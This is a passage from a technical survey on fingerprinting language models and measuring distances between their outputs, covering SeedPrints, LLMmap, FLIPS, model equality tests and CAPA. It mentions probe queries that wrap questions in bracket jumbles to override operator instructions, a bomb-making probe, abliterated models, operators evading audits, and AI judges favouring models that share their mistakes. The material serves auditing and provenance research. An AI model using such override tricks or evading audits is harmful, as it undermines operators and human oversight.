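1. Generate $n$ sequences of random vectors and feed them to both models in place of token embeddings. No real text is involved, so neither model can be responding to something it memorised.
2. Record each model's output at the end of each sequence. This can be the logits, with one dimension per token, or the activations of the last layer.
3. Average each output dimension over all the sequences. Find the dimensions with the lowest averages in each model, and keep those that appear on both lists.
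4. Apply softmax across the remaining dimensions for each sequence, so that only their relative values count.
5. For each dimension, compute Kendall's rank correlation between the two models' values:

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Here $C$ is the number of pairs of sequences that the two models put in the same order, and $D$ is the number they put in opposite orders.
6. Compare these correlations with ones computed the same way from random numbers. If they are significantly higher (p < 0.01), conclude that the models have a common origin.

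A Kendall's $\tau$ of 0.006 would mean that the models order 50.3% of the pairs the same way, compared with 50% for unrelated models. This difference is undetectable in a single dimension, because with 10,000 sequences chance alone gives $\tau$ a standard deviation of about 0.0067. Averaging over 100 independent dimensions would reduce the standard deviation to about 0.00067. Even allowing for noise in the random baseline, the gap would be about six standard errors, far more than chance would produce.

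Tong and colleagues use the lowest averages because training raises the logit of the right token and lowers all the others, which should make the low end more stable. Li and colleagues describe the same test with the highest averages, but their p-values for last-layer activations are identical to those in the 2025 version of *SeedPrints*. Separate runs would not match to the last digit, because the baseline consists of fresh random numbers. One of the two descriptions is probably wrong, and it is unclear whether the published results came from the lowest or the highest averages.

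#### Results on seeds and further training

In the 2025 version, Tong and colleagues trained four small Llama-type models on the same web text, about 10 billion tokens, in the same order, changing only the initialisation seed. The test linked each trained model to its own untrained version, with p-values from 0.0000000004 to 0.007. It linked none of them to an untrained version with another seed, where the lowest p-value was 0.035.

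SeedPrints also recognised a model as a descendant of the original after further training on computer code. Four rival methods did not, giving it similarity scores between 0.12 and 0.59 when the cut-off was 0.8. A model from another seed that had the same further training on code did not match. Among larger models, the test linked Llama-2-7B to CodeLlama-7B, which had trained on a further 500 billion tokens. But the p-value was 0.002, compared with less than $10^{-40}$ for descendants with under 2 billion tokens of extra training, so the signal may not survive much more training.

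One result suggests that the random baseline is not quite right. Tong and colleagues got a p-value of 1.000 when they compared a trained model's logits with those of an unrelated model further trained on children's stories. Because the test detects only unusually high correlations, a value this close to 1 means that the correlations were far lower than those of the random numbers. Unrelated models should rarely produce such a result if the baseline describes them well. A likely cause is that a real network's output dimensions influence one another, whereas the baseline's numbers are independent. The deviation was harmless here, but one of the same size in the other direction would have produced a false match.

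#### Comparison with other methods on LeaFBench

LeaFBench is a benchmark for detecting copied language models. Tong and colleagues used 58 of its models from six families, including versions altered by fine-tuning, reduced numerical precision, merging and distillation. They compared each family's base and instruction-tuned models with all 58, for a total of 696 pairs. Their measures included the AUC and the KS statistic. The AUC is the chance that a method gives a randomly chosen true descendant a higher score than a randomly chosen unrelated model. The KS statistic is the largest gap between the two groups' cumulative score distributions. Both equal 1 when the scores separate the groups perfectly.

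| Method | What it compares | AUC | KS statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic fingerprint | Spread of the attention weights in each layer | 0.995 | 0.989 |
| ICS | Quantities calculated from the weights | 0.994 | 0.943 |
| SeedPrints | Responses to random vectors | 0.992 | 0.992 |
| REEF | Internal activations on the same inputs | 0.914 | 0.739 |
| Gradient | Gradients | 0.778 | 0.483 |

SeedPrints matches the best rival methods here. It outperformed them in harder cases, such as linking a trained model to its untrained version or recognising a descendant trained on code. According to the ICLR abstract, earlier evaluations mostly tested models after fine-tuning, where relationships are easier to detect.

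The practical drawback of SeedPrints is that it needs logits or last-layer activations, and ordinary commercial interfaces don't let users feed random vectors into a network. An investigator with this much access will usually have the weights too, and the two strongest rivals on LeaFBench use the weights directly. Another weight-based method, *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025), addresses almost the same question as SeedPrints, which is whether two models started from independent random values. It compares the similarity of two sets of weights with that of many simulated copies. On 21 models of the Llama 2 type, it gave extremely small p-values for all 69 related pairs. It assumes that nobody has tried to disguise the relationship. The 2025 version of *SeedPrints* doesn't include this method in its comparison.

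### Identifying a model from its text alone

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) built *LLMmap* for someone who can only chat with an application and wants to know which model is behind it. That person doesn't know the operator's instructions, the temperature or any added documents, each of which changes the replies. A good query must therefore get different replies from different models, but similar replies from the same model in different settings.

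Pasquini and colleagues wrote about 50 candidate queries, then built a set by repeatedly adding the query that improved accuracy most. They trained a small neural network to identify the model from its replies, using examples from 75 settings per model. With eight queries, the network picked the right model out of 42 in 95.3% of cases, in settings it had not seen during training. Three queries were enough for 90%.

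Random strings of characters did poorly on their own, but Pasquini and colleagues found that adding them to a varied set of queries can improve it, because some models respond to them in distinctive ways. They don't report the size of the improvement, and none of the eight queries they finally chose is a purely random string. The closest is a greeting that switches from French to Spanish. Three others wrap a question in a jumble of brackets, which helps override the operator's instructions. The rest include a request for bomb-making instructions and questions about the size and cut-off date of the training data. Even false answers to such questions can be useful. For example, SOLAR's answers name OpenAI as its developer, although the model comes from Upstage. Pasquini and colleagues also suggest adding anomalous tokens, but did not test them and consider their reliability uncertain.

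The weakness of random strings in LLMmap is consistent with the SeedPrints results because the two methods get very different amounts of information from each input. SeedPrints records exact values in many dimensions for thousands of inputs, so it can average away almost all the noise. LLMmap gets one randomly sampled reply to each of eight queries, so it can detect only large differences between models. Asking a model who made it produces such a difference. Many chat models probably give much the same confused reply to gibberish, and sampling hides the small differences in their underlying probabilities.

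In the 2023 experiment, the base model ada gave "Re" a probability of 0.30%, compared with 0.20% for davinci. Someone who can see probabilities can find this difference with one query to each model, but someone who sees only text would need about 12,000 replies to distinguish the two rates by two standard deviations. By contrast, code-davinci-002 gave "dis" a probability of 32%, which would show up within a few replies. The experimenter could link text-davinci-002 and its relatives to their base model by reading samples, but needed the probabilities for the smaller models.

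LLMmap and SeedPrints also treat descendants of a model differently. LLMmap aims to tell one version of a model from another, so changes due to fine-tuning can help it. Pasquini and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with five fine-tuned versions. Replies changed most in a medical model that had started to name OpenAI as its maker, and least in a model that had only stopped refusing harmful requests. An owner who relied on such replies could lose track of a copy after fairly ordinary fine-tuning.

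Even so, text can reveal differences as small as those that SeedPrints detects. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, trained models on the same data and could still tell which one had written a text. A different random seed alone could be enough. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, found that text also distinguishes distilled models, and even versions of one base model made with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. The signal weakened when they altered the wording and surface style of the text, but much of it remained.

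## Empty prompts and requests for random answers

A language model relies mostly on its defaults when it gets an empty prompt or a request for a random answer. Investigators can fingerprint the model from the text of either kind of reply, and requests for random answers can also reveal changes in its configuration.

### Text written without a prompt

In its first stage of training, a language model learns to estimate the probability of a text as a product:

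$$p(x_1,\dots,x_T) = p(x_1)\,p(x_2 \mid x_1)\cdots p(x_T \mid x_1,\dots,x_{T-1})$$

A language model continues a prompt with text that is likely to follow it. If the prompt contains only the marker that separated documents in the training data, the model starts a new document. Documents generated this way are samples from the model's unconditioned distribution, so they should roughly resemble the mixture of documents in the training data, except where later training has changed the model's output.

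Four OpenAI models available in early 2023 responded to this marker with almost the same Java file, part of a "demo-service" written with the Spring Boot framework. They were text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003, code-davinci-002 and code-cushman-001, all at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely token. Two older models, davinci and text-davinci-001, wrote something completely different. At higher temperatures, text-davinci-001 mostly produced news agency articles, while davinci tended to write film reviews and lists of characters.

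The anomalous token " SolidGoldMagikarp" had linked text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 to code-davinci-002, but the two descendants' answers to it hardly resembled each other. With an empty prompt, both returned the same Java file, as did code-davinci-002 and code-cushman-001. The match with code-cushman-001 is harder to explain by ancestry, because that model was probably built on a different base. Perhaps all four trained on the same code, in which case the file is evidence of shared data rather than shared weights. The file also can't distinguish the four models from one another.

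Outsiders could not check whether the Java file came from OpenAI's training data. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, did this kind of check on three models whose training data are public. They generated 10,000 texts from each model without a prompt and searched the data for matching passages. For comparison, they gave each model the first 50 tokens of real training documents, a standard way of extracting memorised text. In three of four comparisons, the models reproduced about as much or more training text without a prompt than with those openings. Most of it was licences, code and templates that occur many times in the data. Unprompted text therefore overrepresents material that has thousands of copies in the training data.

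The fourth comparison used DFM Decoder, an English model that its developers had trained further on a mixture that was two-thirds Danish. Without a prompt, it reproduced the Danish data about as much as it did when given real openings, but this was not true of the original English data. This suggests that recent training strongly influences a model's defaults.

### The topics chat models fall back on

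In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) studied 16 open models from four families, nearly all trained to follow instructions or to reason. They had each model generate 16,000 texts of up to 4,096 tokens each. Every text began with one of 36 short openings, such as "Actually,", "Let's break this down.", "This article presents" or a lone punctuation mark.

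They also left out the chat template, the fixed markers that show a chat model where the user's message ends and its reply begins. Models tended to ask what the user wanted to think about when the template was included, but continued the text when it was left out.

A language model then sorted the texts by topic. Programming and mathematics made up 51.7% of the texts from GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open models, compared with 22.7% for Qwen and 19.9% for DeepSeek. Llama had the smallest share of technical text and wrote more literature (9.1%), psychology (7.6%) and philosophy (6.7%). Qwen often produced multiple-choice exam questions, which Kwon and Zou attribute to exam material in its training data. Another model rated how advanced the programming texts were, and these ratings also differed between families.

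| Family | Models tested | Religious texts | Programming texts rated advanced or expert | Average length of a repeated phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | 2 | under 0.05% | 68.2% | 42 characters |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 4.6% | 56.4% | 143 characters |
| Qwen | 7 | 2.6% | 35.7% | 250 characters |
| Llama | 5 | 1.9% | 27.6% | 218 characters |

The last column covers texts that repeated a phrase of at least ten characters five or more times in a row. This happened in 6.8% of all texts, from 1.9% for DeepSeek to 10.3% for Qwen, and the model usually continued until it reached the token limit. GPT-OSS mostly repeated formatting, such as the marks around code blocks. Polite phrases like "let me know" appeared in over a quarter of the repetitive texts from both Qwen and GPT-OSS, but in only 0.6% of DeepSeek's. These phrases probably come from training as a chat assistant. If so, removing the template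 doesn't return a model to its original state. Llama sometimes repeated links to social media accounts, and one text contained links to real Facebook and Instagram pages.

The openings were less neutral than Kwon and Zou intended. Phrases like "This study analyzes" led to more responses about medicine and biology, presumably because they sound like the start of a research paper. The labels are also approximate, since those from the sorting model, one of the 16, matched a second model's on only 75% of a sample. But the main differences between families remained when other models did the labelling and when the researchers used only half of the openings.

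A simple classifier given one text at a time identified the family in 80.4% of cases and the exact model in 49.6%. Always guessing Qwen would get the family right about 44% of the time, and a random guess among 16 models would be right about 6% of the time. Most errors were between closely related models that differed only in size. As with the Java file, unprompted text seems to be better evidence of a developer's data and methods than of a particular set of weights.

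How often a model writes about a subject is also weak evidence of its ability in that subject. GPT-OSS wrote about law in under 0.2% of its texts, the lowest share of any family, but Kwon and Zou note that it doesn't necessarily do worse on legal benchmarks.

### Favourite numbers and other random answers

Most commercial services apply a chat template that users can't remove, so an outside investigator needs a prompt that works as an ordinary message. In *One Token Is Enough*, Tomáš Bruckner sent his ten short requests to 165 models through OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers. The requests cover letters, cities, coin flips, and random numbers, words, colours and animals, as well as a favourite number and colour. He sent each one in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, usually 30 times per language. The survey produced 326,047 replies and cost $34.44.

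The answers were far from random. Their median entropy was 1 bit, the same as a choice between two equally likely answers, whereas a truly random number from 1 to 100 has 6.64 bits. When asked in English for a number in that range, Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53.

Bruckner compared models using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of answers have the same distribution and 1 when they have no answer in common. For a single request, the median divergence was 0.075 between two halves of one model's answers and 0.489 between different models. He then averaged the divergences over all requests and assigned each model to the family of its nearest neighbour. This method classified 59.5% of models correctly, compared with 18.4% by chance. These results include 17 models from unrelated developers labelled "other",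 only one of which was classified correctly. The method was right for about 66% of the remaining models.

Later training can erase the family resemblance. Nvidia's Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super, which is built on Llama 3.3, was closer to Qwen models than to any Llama model.

A customer usually wants to know only whether a service is running the model it advertises. The customer accepts the claim if the service's distance from a trusted copy is below a threshold. Lowering the threshold rejects more genuine models but accepts fewer impostors. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the share of genuine models rejected equals the share of impostors accepted. It was 7.3% with all 40 combinations of request and language, 10.6% with eight and 23.3% with one.

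These figures are probably optimistic. In the genuine cases, Bruckner compared two halves of one set of replies, collected over the same period from the same mix of providers. When he compared the same model at different providers, the AUC fell from 0.971 to 0.880. The survey also left out models that can't answer without a hidden reasoning phase, so it doesn't show whether the method works on them.

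Several services gave unexpected results. Palmyra X5, which the company Writer sells as its own model, was at a distance of 0.141 from an open Qwen model. Two halves of one model's answers typically differ by 0.140, so this method cannot distinguish the two models. There were also 34 cases in which two providers offered the same model, and in ten of them the distance exceeded Bruckner's cut-off, the 5th percentile of distances between different models. He describes these ten pairs as further apart than two distinct models typically are, but the cut-off shows only that they were further apart than the closest 5% of different models. His description does fit the most extreme pair, two providers' versions of Llama 3.2 3B, whose distance of 0.716 was well above the median of 0.463 for different models. Updated weights or reduced numerical precision could explain such gaps without any deception.

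A longer random answer contains more information. In *One Sequence Is Enough*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked each of 51 models for 294 random integers between 1 and 355. The models included recent ones such as GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, so better models still give distinctive answers. Their classifier identified the correct model 92.7% of the time from a single reply and 97.1% of the time from four. With only the first 32 integers of one reply, its accuracy was 50.3%. In 37 of its 55 errors on single replies, it confused models from the same developer.

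However, Meng and colleagues collected the replies through several interfaces and did not control the operators' instructions or the sampling settings. They then randomly split each model's replies into training and test sets. If most of a model's replies came through one interface, the classifier may have partly learned to recognise the interface.

### Recognising a configuration

Settings affect a model's responses, which makes the model harder to identify. Richardeau and colleagues designed FLIPS to detect this effect. They define an instance as a model with its exact weights, instructions and sampling settings. Two instances with the same weights can behave very differently, for example if one operator has told the model to ignore all rules.

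Their prompt asks for 500 symbols and includes a short example. The standard tests that FLIPS runs on the resulting ones and zeros come from NIST, the US standards agency. One of the simplest compares the number of ones, $n_1$, with the number of zeros, $n_0$, in a sequence of length $n$:

$$s = \frac{n_1 - n_0}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With fair coin flips, $s$ lies between −2 and 2 about 95% of the time. A reply with 280 ones and 220 zeros is suspiciously unbalanced, with $s$ at 2.7. Another test counts runs, which are unbroken blocks of one symbol. 500 fair flips contain about 250 runs, with a standard deviation of 11, so a reply with 300 runs switches symbols far too often. Other statistics describe the opening bits and measure how often a one follows each pattern of up to three preceding bits.

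A classifier made of many small decision trees learns each instance's typical deviations by training on 300 replies per instance. To identify an unknown instance from 32 replies, the program adds up the log probabilities that the classifier gives for each reply. It uses the totals to choose the underlying language model, and a second classifier then chooses among that model's instances. Accuracy rises with the number of replies, from 60% with eight to 77% with 32 and 83% with 64.

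The method works because chance has little effect on which words the models choose. Richardeau and colleagues examined the word probabilities in some of the sequences and found that, for most word pairs, the two words' probabilities were within a factor of two of each other at fewer than a quarter of the positions. At the other positions, one word was more than twice as likely as the other, and this difference depends on the model's weights, the instructions and everything written so far.

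The paper's first version reported much higher accuracy because of a mistake in the code, and the conference listing for Richardeau and colleagues still gives 96%. When the program could not compute a test for a reply, it filled the gap with the average for the instance that produced the reply, which revealed the correct answer. Fixing this mistake lowered the original method's accuracy with eight replies from 96.2% to 24.6%, below the 33% that LLMmap reached after retraining on the same instances. The corrected FLIPS does much better, but it learns from 300 replies per instance, while LLMmap had 40, so some of its lead may come from extra data and tuning.

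FLIPS rarely confused two language models or two temperatures. It misidentified the instructions a model had been given more often, but still only a quarter as often as random guessing would. It recognised 86% of samples from models told to act as an "evil trusted confidant", but only 57% from models told that the user was conservative and 55% from models told that the user was liberal.

### A model with its refusals removed

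The part of the FLIPS experiments most clearly relevant to safety involves abliterated models, whose weights have been edited to stop them refusing requests. The experiments included abliterated versions of five of the 25 language models. LLMmap, used as its designers released it, generally mistook them for the originals, whereas FLIPS did so less often and recognised them 75% of the time.

An owner tracking stolen copies wants an edited model $m'$ to keep the fingerprint of the original $m$. But if $F(m') = F(m)$, no rule for comparing fingerprints can tell the two models apart. LLMmap nearly meets this condition, partly because its classifier was trained to give all settings of a model the same label. An abliterated model's reply to LLMmap's query about bomb-making would probably reveal the edit, but its other replies apparently resemble the original's closely enough to outweigh that one.

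A regulator who suspected this edit could send some harmful requests and see whether the model refused. A fingerprint would be more useful for detecting changes that nobody had thought to test for. The 75% figure doesn't measure how well FLIPS would detect such changes, because FLIPS had already learned from replies by the same abliterated models.

FLIPS did poorly in the more relevant test, in which Richardeau and colleagues left a tenth of the instances out of the training data. At the rates they measured, if 96 of 1,000 checks were of new instances, FLIPS would catch about 39 of them and raise about 133 false alarms. If only 10 were new, it would catch about four and raise about 146 false alarms.

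New instances are hard to spot because most have a near-duplicate in the database. In 91% of cases, the closest match that FLIPS found differed from the new instance in only one respect, such as the instructions or the temperature. When the researchers removed these near-duplicates, the AUC for detecting new instances rose from 0.69 to 0.85. A regulator checking for edits to an approved model can't remove the near-duplicate, because the approved model has to be in the database.

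Richardeau and colleagues also assume that the operator is honest. A dishonest operator could recognise the request for random words and pass it to the approved model. The researchers compare the method to a licence plate, which is useful for routine checks even though people can forge it.

Storing a model's weights at lower precision or using a different temperature changes the fingerprint, so even a correct alarm wouldn't show that the model had become dangerous. The regulator would have to repeat at least part of the original audit to find out whether the change mattered.

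## Measuring how far apart two models' outputs are

An alarm from FLIPS shows that a model has changed, but not by how much. To measure the change, an investigator needs a distance between the two models' outputs. The choice of distance depends on whether the investigator can see labels, probabilities or only text, and each common distance misses some kinds of difference.

### Labels and probabilities

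The simplest measure is the disagreement rate, the share of inputs to which two models give different answers. If $\hat y_i$ and $\hat y'_i$ are the models' answers to input $i$, then

$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\hat y_i \neq \hat y'_i]$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a mismatch and 0 for a match.

Accuracy limits how large this number can be. Two models can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so the rate can't exceed the sum of their error rates, as *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) proves. Two classifiers that are each 95% accurate disagree on at most 10% of inputs, however differently they work. One correction in the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) places $d$ between the lowest and highest values that the error rates $e$ and $e'$ allow:

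$$\frac{d - |e - e'|}{\min(e + e', 1) - |e - e'|}$$

If two models have error rates of 10% and 8%, they must disagree on between 2% and 18% of inputs. An observed rate of 12% is 10 points above the minimum in a 16-point range, so it scores 10/16, or about 0.63, which is a lot of disagreement for two models this accurate.

This correction is no use for noise, which has no right answers. Cohen's kappa needs none, because it corrects for how often each model uses each label:

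$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

In the formula for kappa, $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected from the label frequencies alone. If two networks both label every noise image "bird", as DenseNet did in Somepalli and colleagues' pictures, $p_o$ and $p_e$ are both 1 and kappa is undefined.

Labels also don't show how confident a model is. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two models choosing between two options, where one assigns them probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 and the other assigns 0.51 and 0.49. Their labels differ, although their probabilities are nearly identical. A model at 0.99 and 0.01 gives the same label as one at 0.51 and 0.49, although the first is almost certain and the second is almost guessing.

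The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which Bruckner used for his one-word answers, avoids this problem. For two sets of probabilities $p$ and $q$ with average $m$, it is

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_o p_o \log_2\frac{p_o}{m_o} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_o q_o \log_2\frac{q_o}{m_o}$$

The first pair of models scores about 0.0003 and the second pair 0.27. The divergence still doesn't adjust for accuracy, so two good models can look alike just because both put most of their probability on the right answer. It also requires both models to choose from the same list of outputs. Language models from different developers usually have different vocabularies, so an investigator can't apply it directly to their next-token probabilities.

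### Log-likelihoods of whole texts

*Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) gets around the vocabulary problem by comparing the probabilities that models give to whole texts. The logarithm of a text's probability under model $i$ is its log-likelihood, $\ell_i(x)$. Computing it for a fixed list of $N$ texts gives each model a vector of $N$ numbers. The method then subtracts each model's own average from its vector, and subtracts the average vector of all the models from the result. If $q_i$ is the final vector for model $i$, then

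$$\frac{\lVert q_i - q_j\rVert^2}{N} = \operatorname{Var}_x\big[\ell_i(x) - \ell_j(x)\big] \approx 2\,\mathrm{KL}(p_i, p_j)$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra length needed to encode text from one model using the other's probabilities.

If one model's log-likelihood is lower than another's by the same amount on every text, the variance in the middle is zero and the models appear identical by this distance. Comparing the original vectors keeps that difference, because their squared distance adds $N$ times the squared difference between the two models' average log-likelihoods.

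The paper applied the method to 1,018 models, using 10,000 passages of up to 1,024 bytes from the Pile, a public collection of training text. A model with 7 billion weights took about ten minutes on one graphics processor. The models closest to Llama-3-8B were mostly derived from it. An apparent re-upload was 0.000 bits per byte of text away, and a version trained on medical data was 0.206 away.

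But a small distance doesn't prove that one model descends from another. DeepSeek's 7-billion-weight base model was closest to a larger DeepSeek model with a different design, at 0.194 bits per byte. The smaller model's own chat version was almost twice as far from it, at 0.364. Similar training data probably explains why the two differently designed models were so close, and it may also explain the Java file that several OpenAI models wrote without a prompt.

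The 10,000 texts also gave far fewer than 10,000 independent measurements of the models, since 82 dimensions captured 95% of the variation among the models. JDP hopes to separate a million candidates with twenty independent splits, but if responses to noise are similarly redundant, getting those splits would take many more than twenty inputs.

The squared distance between two models' vectors estimates their KL divergence only if both models' probabilities are close to the true distribution of the texts. Across pairs drawn from 287 models with a shared vocabulary, the squared distances had a correlation of 0.904 with a separate estimate of the divergence. Random tokens would violate the assumption, because language models learn to give such strings very low probabilities. According to the paper, the vectors should still be useful for telling models apart in such cases, but the distance would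 no longer estimate the divergence.

### Testing generated text

Few commercial services will compute the probability of a text that a customer supplies. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test that needs only generated text. The investigator sends the same prompts to a trusted copy of a model, with output distribution $P$, and to a commercial service, with distribution $Q$. The test then asks whether replies from different sources resemble each other less than replies from the same source do. It measures this with the maximum mean discrepancy:

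$$\mathrm{MMD} = \mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim P}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim Q}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P,\,y'\sim Q}[k(y,y')]$$

The function $k$ scores the similarity of two replies to the same prompt. The version that worked best in the experiments counts the positions at which both replies have the same token. To judge whether a discrepancy is too large to be chance, the investigator can shuffle the replies between the two sources many times and recompute the discrepancy after each shuffle.

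With this choice of $k$, the formula reduces to

$$\mathrm{MMD} = \sum_i \sum_v \big(P_i(v) - Q_i(v)\big)^2$$

where $P_i(v)$ is the probability that the trusted copy's reply has token $v$ at position $i$. The test therefore compares how often each token appears at each position, and ignores how tokens go together. Suppose one model writes "red red" or "blue blue" with equal probability, and another writes "red blue" or "blue red". The two models never give the same reply, but the discrepancy is zero.

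This weakness mattered little in practice. Gao and colleagues asked models to continue 25 snippets of Wikipedia and collected an average of ten 50-token replies per snippet. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test detected altered models with a median power of 77.4%, meaning it caught them in about three-quarters of trials. The alterations were reduced numerical precision and a hidden watermark in the text. The test did much worse at detecting the mildest reduction in precision, from 32 to 16 bits.

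It could also usually detect fine-tuning after 42 training steps, even when the fine-tuning data was computer code and the test used only Wikipedia. A small change to a model can therefore show up on inputs unrelated to it.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 versions of Meta's Llama models, offered by nine companies, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. Each test cost less than a dollar and had a false-alarm rate of 1%, which would produce fewer than one false alarm in 31 tests on average. Every Llama model that Perplexity offered failed the test, and its version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

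A failed test doesn't reveal the cause, which could be compression, a wrong setting or different software. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found large discrepancies even between copies of one model running on different software, including at the provider Together.ai, which had passed all of Gao and colleagues' tests. It also found that the test rarely detected reduced precision in smaller models. Its power stayed below 0.2 and was usually close to 0.05, the level expected by chance with a 5% false-alarm rate. Both studies used 50-token replies at the same temperature, so those settings don't explain the disagreement. A pass is therefore weak evidence that a provider hasn't changed the model.

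An investigator who can compute probabilities with the trusted copy can also use a rank-based test by Zhu and colleagues, described in *DiFR* (2025). For each prompt, the investigator collects one reply from the service and typically 100 from the trusted copy, then uses the copy's probabilities to rank the service's reply among the others. If both sources run the same model, every rank is equally likely, so a surplus of high or low ranks reveals a difference.

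### Shared mistakes and AI judges

Goel and colleagues wanted to know whether two models make the same mistakes more often than their accuracies would predict. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. Raw agreement therefore makes accurate models look similar even when their mistakes are unrelated. Their measure, CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement), corrects for this on multiple-choice questions:

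$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\mathrm{obs}} - c_{\mathrm{exp}}}{1 - c_{\mathrm{exp}}}$$

The observed agreement $c_{\mathrm{obs}}$ is the average of $\sum_o p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$ over all questions, where $p_1(o)$ and $p_2(o)$ are the probabilities the models give to option $o$. It is the chance that both models would pick the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. For questions with $m$ options, the agreement expected from independent models is

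$$c_{\mathrm{exp}} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + \frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{m-1}$$

where $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ are the average probabilities the models give to the right answer. If there are four options and both averages are 0.7, the expected agreement is 0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52. An observed agreement of 0.64 then gives a CAPA of 0.12/0.48 = 0.25.

CAPA is a poor tool for recognising copies of an uncertain model. Suppose a model always gives a probability of 0.7 to the right answer and 0.1 to each of the three wrong ones. Its observed agreement with an exact copy of itself is 0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52, which is also the agreement expected by chance, so the CAPA is zero, the same as for an unrelated model. The investigator can avoid this by recording only each model's top answer and treating it as certain, which CAPA also allows.

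Goel and colleagues used CAPA to study AI oversight, their term for using language models to evaluate or train other models. They had nine models judge the answers of 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions, without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own. The correlation between score and similarity averaged 0.84. Part of this correlation arises because better models are more similar to capable judges and also deserve higher scores, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the small Qwen model scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model scored 51%.

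This weakens AI oversight because a judge that makes the same mistakes as the model it grades will tend to mark them as correct. Choosing a judge from another developer helps only if it makes different mistakes, and models' mistakes may be growing more alike. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its band. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped, even after the adjustment for chance. A panel of strong judges could therefore miss the same errors.

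Strong models trained on a weaker model's labels also improved more on tasks where the two models had made different mistakes. All of these results are correlations, and Goel and colleagues note that proving causation would require a way to make one model less similar to another without making it less capable. They measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions, using models from 2024 and earlier.

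The measures differ in what they require from the suspect model and in whether they can handle meaningless inputs.

| Measure | What the suspect model must provide | Use on meaningless inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement rate | One label per input | Possible, but tells little if each model gives all noise one label |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | Probabilities, or enough repeated answers to estimate them | Possible |
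| Log-likelihood distance | The probability of a supplied text | Possible, but no longer estimates KL divergence |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | About ten text replies per prompt | Possible |
| CAPA | Answers or probabilities on multiple-choice questions | Impossible, as it needs right answers |

### Which inputs separate models best

Choosing inputs well can greatly reduce the number of queries needed. A simple method from Godinot and colleagues, for example, uses real inputs that the owner's model gets wrong. If the owner's model has an accuracy $\alpha$ of 90%, the suspect has an accuracy $\alpha'$ of 92%, and their disagreement rate $\delta$ is 12%, each such input has a probability of at least $(\delta - (1-\alpha'))/(1-\alpha) = 0.04/0.10 = 0.4$ of separating the models, compared with 0.12 for a random real input.

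A single mismatch shows that the suspect model is not an unaltered copy. For an unrelated model, the chance of seeing no mismatch in $n$ queries is $0.6^n$ with misclassified inputs and $0.88^n$ with random ones. The owner therefore needs 6 misclassified inputs or 24 random ones to have a 95% chance of finding a mismatch.

The true advantage is larger, because the bound ignores part of what the accuracies imply. The suspect is right 2 percentage points more often, so the inputs that only the owner's model gets wrong must outnumber those that only the suspect gets wrong by 2 points. Since all disagreements together make up 12% of inputs, at most 5% can be cases where only the suspect is wrong. The other 7% or more fall within the 10% that the owner's model gets wrong, so each misclassified input separates the models with probability at least 0.7. Three queries are then enough. In general,

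$$\delta_C \ge \frac{\delta + \alpha' - \alpha}{2(1-\alpha)}$$

where $\delta_C$ is the probability that the models disagree on one of the owner's errors. This is never weaker than the published bound, because disagreement can't exceed the sum of the error rates. If the two models are equally accurate and do differ, it shows that misclassified inputs beat random ones whenever that accuracy is above 50%.

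These calculations apply to unaltered copies. Retraining a stolen model changes some of its answers, so the owner has to tolerate some mismatches. Godinot and colleagues compared their method with more complex ones on altered copies. IPGuard and ModelDiff use adversarial examples, ZestOfLIME uses modified versions of real images, and SAC starts from misclassified images but compares the answers for every pair. The table shows the share of stolen models that each method caught with 100 queries, at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

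| Method | Stolen model adapted to new data | Some weights removed | New model trained on the original's probabilities | New model trained on the original's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random real images | 48% | 71% | 46% | 7% |
| IPGuard | 100% | 94% | 64% | 12% |
| ModelDiff | 100% | 94% | 59% | 14% |
| ZestOfLIME | 78% | 86% | 74% | 38% |
| SAC | 100% | 92% | 81% | 59% |
| Misclassified images | 100% | 91% | 78% | 46% |

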